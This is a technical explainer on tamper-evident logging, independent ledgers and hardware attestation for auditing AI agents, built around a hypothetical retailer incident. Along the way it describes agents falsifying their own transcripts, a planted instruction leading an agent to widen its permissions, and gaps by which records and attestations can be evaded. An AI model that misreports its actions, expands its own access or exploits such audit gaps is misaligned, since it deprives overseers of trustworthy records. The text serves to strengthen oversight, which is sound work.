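1. Before the log starts, the logger and a trusted machine somewhere else agree on the first key, K₁.
2. For each entry, the logger extends the hash chain, computes the code with the current key, derives the next key and erases the current one.
3. Later, the trusted machine starts from K₁, derives every key in turn and checks every code.

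An intruder who takes over after entry 50 finds K₅₁. Hashing it repeatedly gives all later keys, but the hash can't feasibly be reversed, so the intruder can't recover K₅₀ or any earlier key. The intruder can therefore delete old entries but can't write convincing replacements. The logger also uses its last key to write a closing record, so a truncated log will lack a valid one. A server crash would have the same effect, so a missing record alone doesn't prove an intrusion. Bellare and Yee (2001; first written up in 1998) treated the idea more formally and applied it to access logs on machines that intruders break into.

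The scheme depends on the logger erasing the old keys. A nightly backup or a snapshot of a virtual machine could preserve K₁, and anyone who found it could forge the whole log. The owner of the trusted machine could also forge it, because that machine needs K₁ to check the log. The retailer could therefore use such a log as evidence against the contractor, but a customer who suspected the retailer would have no reason to accept it.

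Schneier and Kelsey also say that no cryptography can stop an intruder who has taken over a machine from choosing what it logs from then on, or from deleting the log file. Preventing deletion takes hardware that can't erase data.

### Checking one entry among millions

To check a hash chain, someone has to rehash every entry since the last trusted digest. That is slow for a long log, and it means showing an outsider everything in between. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The logger hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those in pairs, until a single value is left, the root. For eight entries, the tree looks like this:

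```
                      R
              /               \
          H1-4                 H5-8
         /    \               /    \
     H12        H34       H56        H78
    /   \      /   \     /   \      /   \
   L1   L2    L3   L4   L5   L6    L7   L8
```

L6 is the hash of entry 6, H56 is the hash of L5 and L6 joined together, and so on up to the root R. Suppose an auditor holds R and wants to know whether entry 6 is in the log. The logger sends the entry and three hashes: L5, H78 and H1-4. The auditor then does the following:

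1. Hash entry 6 to get L6.
2. Hash L5 and L6 together to get H56.
3. Hash H56 and H78 together to get H5-8.
4. Hash H1-4 and H5-8 together, and compare the result with R.

If the hashes match, entry 6 is in the log in exactly that form, and the auditor has confirmed this without seeing the other seven entries. This inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so doubling the log adds only one hash. A million entries need twenty hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and twenty SHA-256 hashes take up 640 bytes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that its prototype returned a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million events, where a classic hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

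The auditor also needs to know that the log has only grown. Suppose the auditor noted the root when the log held six entries. That root was the hash of H1-4 and H56 together. The log now holds eight entries and has the root R. The logger sends H1-4, H56 and H78. The auditor hashes the first two together, which should give the old root, then combines all three as in the diagram, which should give R. If someone had altered any of the first six entries, no three hashes would pass both tests. The three hashes are called a consistency proof, which also stays short as the log grows.

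Tamper-evident logging doesn't take much computing power. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports a Merkle log for small devices that handled over 130,000 entries a second and needed less than 5 megabytes of memory for 100,000 records.

### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest operator could keep two logs, one recording that a contractor started the training script and the other that a scheduler did. The operator shows one to the insurer and the other to the regulator. Both logs are internally consistent and have a valid signature on their root, so the insurer and the regulator find nothing wrong until they compare roots.

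In Crosby and Wallach's scheme, whoever adds an entry receives a signed commitment from the logger and immediately passes it on to several auditors. The auditors share their commitments with each other and demand consistency proofs between them. This only works if the auditors carry out the checks. Crosby and Wallach point out that whoever controls the logger can tamper freely with any entry they know nobody will audit.

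*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes Certificate Transparency, the largest system of this kind. Public logs record the certificates browsers use to identify websites, so that a site's owner can notice a certificate that should not have been issued. According to *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), the original standard noted the danger of split views but left the exchange of signed roots to future work.

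Newer logs use witnesses instead. A witness is an independent server that stores the last root it signed for a log. As transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* explains, the witness signs a new root only after checking a consistency proof. The specification *tlog cosignature* lets readers require signatures from a certain number of witnesses before they trust an entry. If readers require two signatures and there are three witnesses, two conflicting histories would need four signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If there are four witnesses and readers still require two signatures, the operator could get each history signed by a different pair. Witness infrastructure is also still new, and transparency.dev lists test witnesses that are already running and a production witness still in preparation.

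Readers can also skip checks without realising it. *Transparency Logs*, from transparency.dev, warns that people often run only some of the checks and believe they have verified the log. Filippo Valsorda notes that users of newer logs verify inclusion proofs, whereas Certificate Transparency users accept a signed promise that the log will include the certificate. Someone also has to read the entries. The retailer's log could correctly record "contractor starts the training script", and the retailer could still learn nothing for months because nobody looked.

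### Where to lodge the anchor

An anchor is useful only to the extent that the people it is meant to guard against can't control it, so a second server under the same administrator adds little. The main options differ in who has to be trustworthy.

| Anchor | How it works | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamping service | An outside authority signs the digest together with the time | The authority's honesty, clock and key |
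| Transparency log | The owner adds the digest to a public Merkle log | The log's operator, or enough of its witnesses |
| Write-once storage | The storage refuses changes and deletions until a set date | Whoever runs the storage |
| Public blockchain | The owner puts the digest in a transaction on a public ledger that many independent computers maintain | That the ledger stays available and nobody can rewrite it |

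Write-once storage can be simple. Schneier and Kelsey mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder couldn't erase the record. Today the large cloud providers offer storage that can be locked for a retention period. Write-once storage preserves the log entries, whereas the other three anchors hold only a digest. If the retailer lost its log, a digest on a blockchain would show that a log had existed but not what was in it.

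Timestamping services and transparency logs cost little. For blockchains, *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) estimates the cost by measuring the computation one anchor takes and applying assumed prices. With one anchor for every 100 events, anchoring 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. It would cost $2.30 on a "layer 2" network, which bundles many transactions and settles them on the main one. Anchoring more often shortens the window an intruder can exploit but costs more. At one event a second, anchoring every ten events leaves a ten-second window and would cost $22.95 on the layer 2 network for the same 100,000 events, while anchoring every thousand leaves a window of almost 17 minutes and would cost 23 cents.

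Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the anchors they compared, only a public blockchain works between parties who never agreed on whom to trust. That seems right, but few investigations need one. They consider a hash chain with write-once storage enough for internal audits, and they did not build the cheaper alternatives to compare them. The retailer's suspects are a contractor, an outsider and its own agent, so anchoring the log with a timestamping service every few minutes would probably be enough. A blockchain would make sense if a business partner accused the retailer of rewriting its own records. Even then, the retailer could delay an inconvenient anchor, and someone outside the company would have to notice that it was late.

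As Brömme explains, an anchor's date shows only that the digest existed by then. The event itself may have happened earlier, and the order of two anchors on a blockchain may reflect fees and network delays more than the order of events.

### Deleting personal data

European law often allows customers to have the retailer delete their personal data, but deleting data from a tamper-evident log is awkward. Removing a customer's message from a hash chain would break every later link.

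The usual solution is to store the encrypted message outside the chain and put only the message's digest in the chained entry. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that approves or refuses an agent's tool calls and keeps its log this way. When the retention period ends, the gateway clears the encrypted text, leaves the entry in place, and records the deletion as a new entry. The chain still verifies, and the log still records each decision and its outcome. With a Merkle tree, the logger can similarly discard an entry and keep its hash. Crosby and Wallach add attributes to the tree, such as categories of events, so that the logger can prove it deleted only what the agreed rules allowed.

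Destroying every copy of an encryption key has the same effect as destroying the text, but this can be hard to do. In Agent Flight Recorder, the software derives each event's key from a batch key, which in turn comes from a master secret. Deleting one event's key achieves nothing, because anyone with the batch key can derive it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge the problem with batch keys and don't promise that erasing data by destroying keys satisfies the law.

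The remaining digest can also reveal the deleted text. If the deleted text was a phone number, for example, anyone with the digest can hash every possible phone number and look for a match. A careful designer therefore mixes a random value into each digest and deletes that value along with the text.

Deletion can remove the evidence an investigator needs most. If a planted instruction in a customer's message led the agent to widen its permissions, the log may still show that a message arrived just before the change, but the message's wording will be gone. If the customer's email provider still has a copy, and the retailer kept any random value that went into the digest, the engineer can hash the copy and check whether it is the message the agent received.

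Logs also pick up passwords and access keys, which nobody should hand to an outside auditor. NovaFabric, a system that packs the record of an agent's run into a signed bundle, scans for these secrets, removes them, and adds a signed note of what it removed and where. The note covers only what the scanner found. In one test scenario, the scanner missed a planted token in all ten runs because its rules did not support the token's format. The repaired rules removed all 14 types of credential in a new test. The earlier rules had also wiped three of nine harmless strings because they matched on length alone, an error that can destroy evidence an investigator needs.

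### Logs built for AI agents

Ordinary agent logs have none of these protections. In June 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili reviewed the documentation of eleven common agent-tracing tools and found none that made its stored records tamper-evident. Several research prototypes from the same year do make their records tamper-evident, all using the standard parts described above.

Agent Flight Recorder writes one entry for each action an agent takes. Each entry records the tool call the model proposed, the rules that applied, any human approval, the command that actually ran and its effect. It also records the documents the agent had read, the code versions and any other agent that delegated the task, but not the model's reasoning. The software chains the entries, seals every hundred of them in a Merkle tree and anchors a digest of each batch on a blockchain.

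Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions and counted how often each version of the system noticed.

| Kind of tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle batches | With anchors as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two conflicting histories | 0% | 0% | 100% |

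The missing 10% is the last entry, where a change goes undetected because no later entry depends on it. The Merkle batches fixed this, but 10,000 events fill exactly 100 batches, so the test never included a partly filled final batch. The high scores in the first two columns also assume that the attacker alters entries without changing the stored digests. An attacker who controlled the server and recomputed all the digests would pass the checks in both of those versions, as the contractor did with four entries, and only the anchored copy would reveal the tampering.

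The protection added little overhead. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. The slowest 1% of events, when the software sealed a batch and signed an anchor, took about 30 milliseconds, which is still far less than most tool calls take.

The structure of the entries may help an investigator as much as the cryptography does. In a simulated prompt-injection attack, a text search of the plain log for safety-rule checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A query on the corresponding field returned only the relevant one. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote both the attack and the queries, so the gap would probably be smaller in an investigation where nobody knew what to look for.

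NovaFabric seals a whole run at once by signing the bundle, obtaining a timestamp from an outside authority and adding the seal to a Merkle log that witnesses can cosign. Its verifier rejected all three kinds of tampering tested: a changed field, a missing seal and an altered timestamp. Each bundle took about 76 kilobytes. Over 100 paired runs, recording added 3.2% to the running time on average, but the 95% interval was −10.5% to 16.9%, so any slowdown was too small to distinguish from the normal variation between runs.

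Kodathala's gateway runs on a machine for which the agent has no credentials, so an agent that gained full control of its own server still couldn't reach the log. This separation matters more than any detail of the gateway's hash chain. Each decision, including the database writes, took at most 0.03 milliseconds. Kodathala tested the detection of edits and deletions only in the software's unit tests and gives no detection rate. The gateway also shares a secret key with each user, so it could forge a user's message, and an outsider would have to trust the operator that it hadn't.

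A signature that only one person can make avoids that weakness. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes such signatures for decisions to restart an agent that has stopped itself. A named person signs both the decision and the system's account of why it stopped, and the record goes into a chained log. The verifier caught all nine kinds of attack that Fernandez tried on 200 records. If the retailer required such a signature for every change of permissions, the engineer could quickly tell approved maintenance from an unapproved change, unless someone had stolen a signing key.

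### Reading the retailer's log

Suppose the retailer anchored the four-entry log at 01:30, 02:30 and 03:30, and every check succeeds. The 02:30 anchor covers entry 2, "02:05 contractor starts the training script", but the 01:30 anchor doesn't. The engineer can conclude that the logger committed to that entry between 01:30 and 02:30 and that nobody has changed it since. If the contractor had removed it on Tuesday, or an administrator had added it then to blame the contractor, a check would have failed.

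The time "02:05" is less certain, because it comes from the server's own clock. Someone who controlled the logger before 02:30 could also have written the entry, or replaced an earlier one, unless the logger used keys that it erased as it went. A false entry would still pass every check.

If a check fails, the engineer has a second change to explain, and the same four causes apply to it. The pattern of the failure helps to choose between them:

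- **One entry doesn't match, and the stored digests after it are untouched.** A failing disk could do this, and so could a careless edit. Garbled characters suggest the disk, while a neatly substituted name suggests a person or an agent.
- **Every entry after a certain date fails, but the text looks normal.** A software update may have changed how the logger encodes events.
- **The oldest entries are missing.** Many programs delete old logs on a schedule, as OpenClaw does.
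- **The chain is internally perfect but disagrees with the anchor.** A fault would hardly ever produce this, because something had to recompute the digests.

The last pattern can result from tampering, but also from restoring the server from a backup. If an administrator restored a backup made at 02:00, the logger would continue from the last entry in that backup and build a new, valid chain that did not lead to the 02:30 anchor. The engineer would have to find out from a source other than the server whether anyone restored it that night.

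## Why a log also needs a second, independent writer

The retailer's four-entry log passes every check against its anchors, so it has integrity, meaning that its entries are unchanged. It may still be incomplete, with relevant events missing, or untrue, with entries that don't match what happened. Suppose that at 02:20 the support agent added a line to its own permissions file and the harness didn't log it. Every digest would still match, because the digests cover only logged entries.

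Even a true log entry can have too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records an agent's database call but omits the query and the data returned. The retailer's engineer would learn little from "agent edited a file" without the file's name.

### Why nobody can prove their own log complete

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that a party can't establish the completeness of its own log by signing and chaining it. In their example, a company claims that a user approves every external email with an attachment before its agent sends it. The approval takes the form of a grant, which names the recipient and the attachment's digest. The proof uses a simple model:

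1. The agent and the team that runs it write their own log and may sign it. They may leave actions out but never invent any.
2. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately records whatever passes through it. The agent and its team can't alter that record.
3. An auditor applies a fixed rule to the records. The rule can answer "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". It is sound if it never answers "supported" when the claim is false, or "contradicted" when the claim is true.

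Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log, which shows two emails in March, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so the rule has to return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

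Signatures and hash chains don't change this, because the signed entries are identical in both versions of March. Any digest of them that the team gave to an outside party is identical too, so every check succeeds both times. In general, if an unapproved email could have gone out without changing any independent record, no sound rule can support the claim. The assumption that the team never invents entries is generous, but dropping it would only add more possible histories to tell apart, so the result would still hold.

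Refuting the claim is easier. One email from the agent is enough if a complete, independent list of grants contains none that covers it.

Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions for supporting such claims. Independent records must cover every relevant action, and evidence that a log is intact does not show that it is complete. Where the policy requires approval, an independent writer must also have recorded the approval and the exact details approved. A change ticket that the retailer's agent wrote and marked as approved would not count. Meeting these conditions may still not be enough. For example, a mail gateway's record proves little if the agent can send email some other way.

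A second record can also reveal a gap without explaining it. In one version of the email example, the agent's signed and chained log passes verification and lists three emails, but the gateway's record shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped its entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The source of the fourth email stays undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the program that connected to it, shows who sent it.

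### What agent harnesses record

Most agents nevertheless leave behind only a record they wrote themselves. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check against something the framework had not written. Three kept append-only audit logs that a reader would have to take on trust, and the other thirteen had no such logs. Fourteen either kept no durable record of a session or rewrote or deleted parts of it in normal operation, so a rewritten session file is not suspicious on its own. Language models did the scoring, and models from two vendors agreed that no framework kept a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check. Human annotators rechecked other parts of the audit but not this finding.

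The researchers then had five harnesses attempt fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real production software in small, artificial projects, and six came from a public benchmark of software repairs. Each harness attempted each task twice per model, for 140 runs with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Three of the harnesses also ran with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for another 84 runs.

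In 28 additional runs to test a harness's own hash chain, a modified version of the harness aider wrote false records. It left out the model's first reply in 14 runs, and in the other 14 it added a closing paragraph, which the model had never written, with a claim that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs because it covered whatever the harness wrote. Agents can also falsify records themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation group METR on a real hacking incident, found that agents had done so on a small scale in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined.

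Records can be incomplete without any deception. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, SWE-agent, a harness that the researchers had not modified, left 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) out of the saved record. The missing calls were spread across 19 runs. In 21 cases the model had sent several calls at once, which SWE-agent doesn't allow, and in 14 it had included a setting that SWE-agent rejects. The other two remain unexplained. SWE-agent returned the rejections to the model but didn't record them, so the model's next step may have been a response to something that a reader can't see. An investigator checking whether the model had tried to change its permissions could miss a rejected attempt.

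### How much a reader can tell from one record

Dai and colleagues also tested how well readers do with such records, using three language models as examiners and separate groups of volunteers for some of the same tasks. To test whether readers could detect tampering, they used a script to make altered copies of 115 records, removing, rewriting or adding one message in each. The examiners saw either the altered copy or the original, never both together.

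| Reader | Named the fault in the software | Flagged altered records | Flagged clean records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Human volunteers | 11 of 14 runs | 37% | 10% |

The records helped the three models work out what went wrong. With only the final code, the models named the fault in 3% to 17% of runs. They were much less reliable at judging whether to trust the record. Gemini caught the most alterations but also flagged 42% of the clean records. Half the records in this test were altered, which is probably far more than an investigator would see in practice. If one record in a hundred were altered, even Claude Sonnet 5 would flag more than ten clean records for every altered one it caught.

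The models also overrated their evidence. They described 87% to 96% of the passages they cited as backed by more than the agent's own account, but only 41% to 69% met that standard under a fixed rule based on where each passage came from.

Missing messages were especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether aider's records were faithful, it rejected all 14 with the invented paragraph but only 7 of the 14 with a missing reply. It also rejected 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek rejected more honest records than records with a missing reply. A stronger model would probably spot more inconsistencies, but it couldn't detect a deletion from the record alone if the remaining entries fit together.

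### Comparing two records in both directions

The remedy in *Hearsay* is a second record, which Dai and colleagues call a ledger. A harness has to call the model and act on the computer, so they record events at both points. One program sits between the harness and the model and logs every request and reply. Another runs on the computer and logs each process that starts, each file that changes, and each process's exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure. The ledger is hash-chained, and a public service timestamps it. A third program copies the harness's own record as it grows, so that later edits to it show up.

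The harness must not be able to write to the ledger or bypass it. At first, both of the ledger's writers used the same database account, and the harness had access to the login details, so it could have inserted entries that appeared to come from the computer side. None of the five harnesses did. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave the writers separate accounts and limited the harness's network access to connections through the logging program.

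*AgentSight* (2025) had already described a tool that observes both model traffic and system activity from outside the agent. *Hearsay* adds a systematic comparison with the harness's own record. A script splits the record into units, each consisting of one model reply, the contents of one tool call, or one tool's output. One check looks for each unit of the ledger in the record to find omissions, and a second looks for each unit of the record in the ledger to find inventions and rewrites. The first check resembles the way financial auditors trace outside confirmations into a company's books to find missing transactions.

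At the retailer, the comparison might look like this:

| Harness's record | Ledger | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Agent looks up an order | The same call | Match |
| No entry | Model requests an edit to the permissions file, and the file changes | Omission |
| Model reports that it changed no settings | No such reply | Invention |

Some mismatches are harmless, because a harness writes some text of its own and the last tool output of a run often never goes back to the model. Most record formats therefore need a short list of exemptions from the comparison. The researchers defined these exemptions by the record's structure and never by its wording, since an adversary could copy exempted wording.

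*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) applies a two-way check to data instead of messages. The check compares the agent's data before and after a run. Every change must match a log entry for an approved and completed action, and every such entry must match a change. This can catch an invented entry, an action that silently failed, or an edit to the wrong file. But under the paper's definition, the agent's own software can report both the log and the changes. Someone else would have to take the before-and-after copies to make the check independent.

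### How many alterations the comparison caught

Dai and colleagues fixed all their rules and exemptions before starting the 84 runs with GPT-5.5. Their script made 66 altered copies of the records, and the two checks caught 64: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. The reverse check flagged none of the 84 unaltered records, though its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5% (at 95% confidence). The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 unaltered records, which were SWE-agent records with missing tool calls.

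On an earlier set of 115 altered records, the checks caught 109, but the number of false alarms depended heavily on whether all the exemptions were fixed in advance. The reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals when it used only the exemptions named beforehand, and one after the researchers had read the records and added more exemptions.

They later ran the remaining two harnesses with GPT-5.5 under the same rules. The checks caught 52 of 56 alterations, and the reverse check again flagged no clean records. To make sure the reverse check wasn't too lenient, they compared 199 clean records with the ledger from a different run, and it flagged all of them. A test against an adversary that knew the rules exposed one gap, which they then closed.

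The benefit came from the mechanical comparison. When the examiners were only given the ledger to read alongside the record, they named the fault about as often as before. The overhead seems manageable. The logging program delayed each model call by about a millisecond, and the stored ledgers took up 2.8 times as much space as the records. Most of that space came from harnesses that rewrite their whole file at every step, since the ledger kept every version.

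### When the harness also deceives the model

A harness can defeat a record of model traffic by giving the model the same false information that it writes in its own record. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed failed test results to passes before the model saw them, so the model traffic matched the harness's record. The computer-side record still contained the test program's exit code, which revealed the false results in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide and raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

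In two of the runs with this harness, the fault remained at the end. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported this when it had only the harness's record, but after also receiving the ledger, it reported both faults as fixed. The sample is tiny, but it shows how a second record can make a report less accurate if the record repeats a falsehood and the reader takes the repetition as confirmation.

An exit code also carries little information. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the checks missed one rewrite, which changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last test output of a run. The harness never sent that output back to the model, and the ledger had no copy of it. An exit code could reveal a false "PASSED", but it couldn't show whether someone had altered the rest of the output.

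### Events that neither record holds

The reverse check skips the prompts that a harness writes, because no other writer can confirm them. Someone who knew this could put fabricated text in those prompts without the check detecting it.

An agent's actions can also take effect long after its run ends. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can create a scheduled job that another program starts hours later. The agent framework's log won't include what that job does. At the retailer, the entry "scheduler starts the maintenance job" could be true even if the agent had edited the job's script the day before. Bao and colleagues' tool keeps a record in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and uses the files the agent wrote to link later activity to the model interaction behind it. The tool slowed three test tasks by at most 8% on average. It traced the cause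 in two case studies, but they have not measured how often it misses a link or draws a false one.

Numbering a log's entries makes missing ones easier to notice. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes that programs outside the agents' control record every model call, tool call, message between agents, memory write and delegated task, and number the entries in each channel. If entry 41 follows entry 39, one is missing. The observing program has to assign the numbers, because an agent that numbered its own entries could leave out an event without skipping a number. Unmonitored channels still leave no trace, so the paper also proposes that the operator publish a signed list of monitored and known unmonitored channels before the system starts. Investigators could then tell evidence that never existed from evidence that has disappeared.

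### Independent of whom?

The results in *Hearsay* also depend on an honest operator, because the same people ran the harnesses and the ledger and could have rewritten both. The model's provider keeps its own copies of the calls, which the operator can't change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs with GPT-5.5. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the checks gave the same findings with either version. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls, so the rest couldn't be checked this way. Each task also lasted at most seven minutes, and the comparison would have many more chances to fail with an agent that runs all night.

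The retailer runs its own model, so no provider has copies of the calls. The retailer could have the operating system record processes and file changes and immediately send each record to another machine. If the agent had no access to that machine, the record would be independent of the agent, but perhaps not of the two administrators. The retailer's card processor keeps a record that nobody at the retailer can change, although it covers only refunds. If it shows a refund through the agent's account at 02:30, and no employee approved it, the agent's permissions had probably changed by then, even if the retailer's own log has no entry for the change.

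## Hardware attestation of what was loaded and run

The retailer's two administrators could still alter most of the records on its servers, but a record kept in hardware would be harder to alter. Many servers have a security chip, or a protected part of the main processor, that holds a digest of the software that started. It signs the digest with a private key that is meant never to leave the hardware, and the signed digest is called an attestation. An administrator can choose what software the server runs, but shouldn't be able to get a signed digest of software it didn't run.

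### Measuring each component before it runs

The most common security chip is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Software can't write a value of its choice into the TPM's measurement registers. It can only submit a measurement, which is the digest of some component, and the chip combines it with the current value:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ measurement)

The main registers return to their starting value only when the machine restarts. A start of the retailer's server might look like this, with invented digests cut to four characters:

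| What does the measuring | What it measures | Measurement | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (restart) | | | 0000 |
| Built-in firmware | Bootloader, which starts the operating system | 4be2 | 9a07 |
| Bootloader | Kernel | c310 | 51fd |
| Kernel | The agent's harness | 77a8 | e26b |

Each component hashes the next one and extends the register with the digest before starting it. A tampered kernel's digest is therefore in the register before the kernel's first instruction runs. The kernel can add more measurements, but it can't remove its own without reversing the hash.

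The formula is the same as for a log's hash chain, but the latest value is stored in hardware. The server also keeps an ordinary list of the individual measurements so readers can see which component differed. The list needs no separate protection, because hashing the entries of an altered list in sequence would not produce the signed value.

Nothing measures the built-in firmware, so anyone reading the measurements has to trust its manufacturer. The TPM doesn't inspect software itself. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that another component has to send it the values. An intruder who takes over the running kernel could therefore submit the approved digest for a harness that the kernel never hashed, though the measurements taken before the takeover would still be correct.

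### Who checks the statement

An administrator could try to hide a change by presenting a statement signed earlier. To prevent this, whoever checks the statement first sends a random number, called a challenge, and the hardware signs it together with the register. Nobody could have predicted the number, so the hardware must have signed after receiving it.

RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, names the parties involved in attestation. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

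| Role | Task | Who might do it for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed measurements, called evidence | The server that runs the agent |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and signing key | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the digests of approved software | The software's publisher, or the engineer for the retailer's own files |
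| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values under a policy | An outside security firm |
| Relying party | Uses the verifier's result to make a decision | The card processor, if it accepts refunds only from approved servers |

One organisation can hold several roles, which matters when insiders are among the suspects. If the two administrators also ran the verifier and supplied the reference values, they could add a tampered kernel to the approved list, and the check would still pass.

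In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier and shows the result to relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. An investigator can work with either model as long as somebody kept the evidence itself, because a stored result of "passed" is of little use if a reference value later turns out to be wrong.

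When a check fails, the list of measurements shows which component differed but not why. A routine kernel update that nobody added to the reference values fails the check just as a malicious kernel would.

### Protected environments on processors and GPUs

Measured boot doesn't protect software once it is running. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware feature that isolates a program or virtual machine from the rest of the computer. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines from the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a shared server. SEV-SNP does this with memory encryption and hardware-enforced access rules, as XCA's *Mior* (2026) explains. When a protected virtual machine starts, the platform records a digest of the machine's initial contents (the launch measurement) and signs it on request.

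A large model runs mostly on GPUs, so the protection must cover them too. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how Nvidia's confidential computing mode works with Intel TDX. The GPU starts in a confidential state, and the hardware and its drivers encrypt traffic between the processor and the GPUs and among the GPUs. The verifier checks both an Intel statement about the virtual machine and an Nvidia report about the GPU, because the GPU report alone would not show which program was sending work to the GPU. The GPU releases the session keys only if the checks succeed.

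Intel, AMD and Nvidia all promise that their secure enclave protections hold even if an attacker fully controls the server's operating system (Goodin, 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*).

The same protection can hinder an investigator by blocking memory imaging. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's detailed GPU tracing also turns off in confidential mode, by design, so that it can't leak protected data. They had to enable a debug mode to time individual commands. To save any records an investigation might need, the retailer would have to set up software inside the protected virtual machine before the incident.

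### What the measurements leave out

A server can pass attestation with the wrong model loaded. The launch measurement covers what the virtual machine starts with, and the GPU report covers the GPU's own firmware and settings. Weights and instructions are usually loaded later as data, so neither one covers them.

| Part of the system | Usually measured? | How an operator can cover it |
|---|---|---|
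| Initial state of the virtual machine | Yes | |
| GPU firmware and confidential mode | Yes, in the GPU's report | |
| Kernel and startup files | Often, depending on the setup | Have each startup stage measure the next |
| Harness and serving software | Only if they are part of a measured image | Build them into the image |
| Base weights and add-ons | No | Hash them while loading, or keep them on a verified read-only disk |
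| System prompt, permissions and tool list | No | Hash each file while loading |
| Agent memory | No | Log a digest of each version |

To include the weights in the attestation, the startup program hashes them and extends a register with the hash. TDX has registers that software can extend after launch, and on SEV-SNP operators can add a virtual TPM for this purpose. The program should hash the same bytes it loads, because if it hashes the file and then reads it again to load it, someone could swap the file in between.

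For a verified read-only disk, the operator builds a Merkle tree over the disk's blocks and includes the root in the startup measurements. The kernel then checks each block as it reads it, so a replaced or damaged block causes a read error. This suits weights, which rarely change, but not an agent's notes, which have no fixed correct value because the agent adds to them as it works.

Another option is to store the weights encrypted and release the key only to a server that has passed attestation. Birkholz and colleagues list this as a way for a manufacturer to protect its model from copying. The key service could also keep its own record of when each server requested the key, which would help an investigator.

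Some operators already measure these parts. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes Microsoft Azure's Confidential AI Inferencing service, whose public attestation policy names the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. Otsuka and colleagues describe a research proposal to put digests of the model's parameters and software version into the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates that identity. A system allowed to train itself would need a new document for every permitted update.

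### The gap between load and use

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes an attestation as a signed statement that a TEE "actually ran the code that the customer wanted to run". For forensic purposes, that description needs qualifying, because the measurement reflects the code only as it was when it was hashed.

Suppose the retailer's server loads the approved harness and weights at 09:00. At 14:00 an intruder exploits a flaw in the harness and changes some weights in memory. At 15:00 the verifier sends a new challenge and receives a freshly signed statement with the correct register value. That value still reflects the measurements taken at 09:00, because nothing has extended the register since.

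An attack can also leave the code unchanged. Otsuka and colleagues describe an attacker who hijacks an agent mid-session through planted text. The agent's credentials stay valid and its model's digest still matches, even though the agent now follows the attacker's instructions.

Run-time measurement narrows the gap for files. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes selected files when a program opens or runs them. It adds each digest and file path to a list and extends a TPM register. If a file has changed since IMA last measured it, opening it again produces a new entry.

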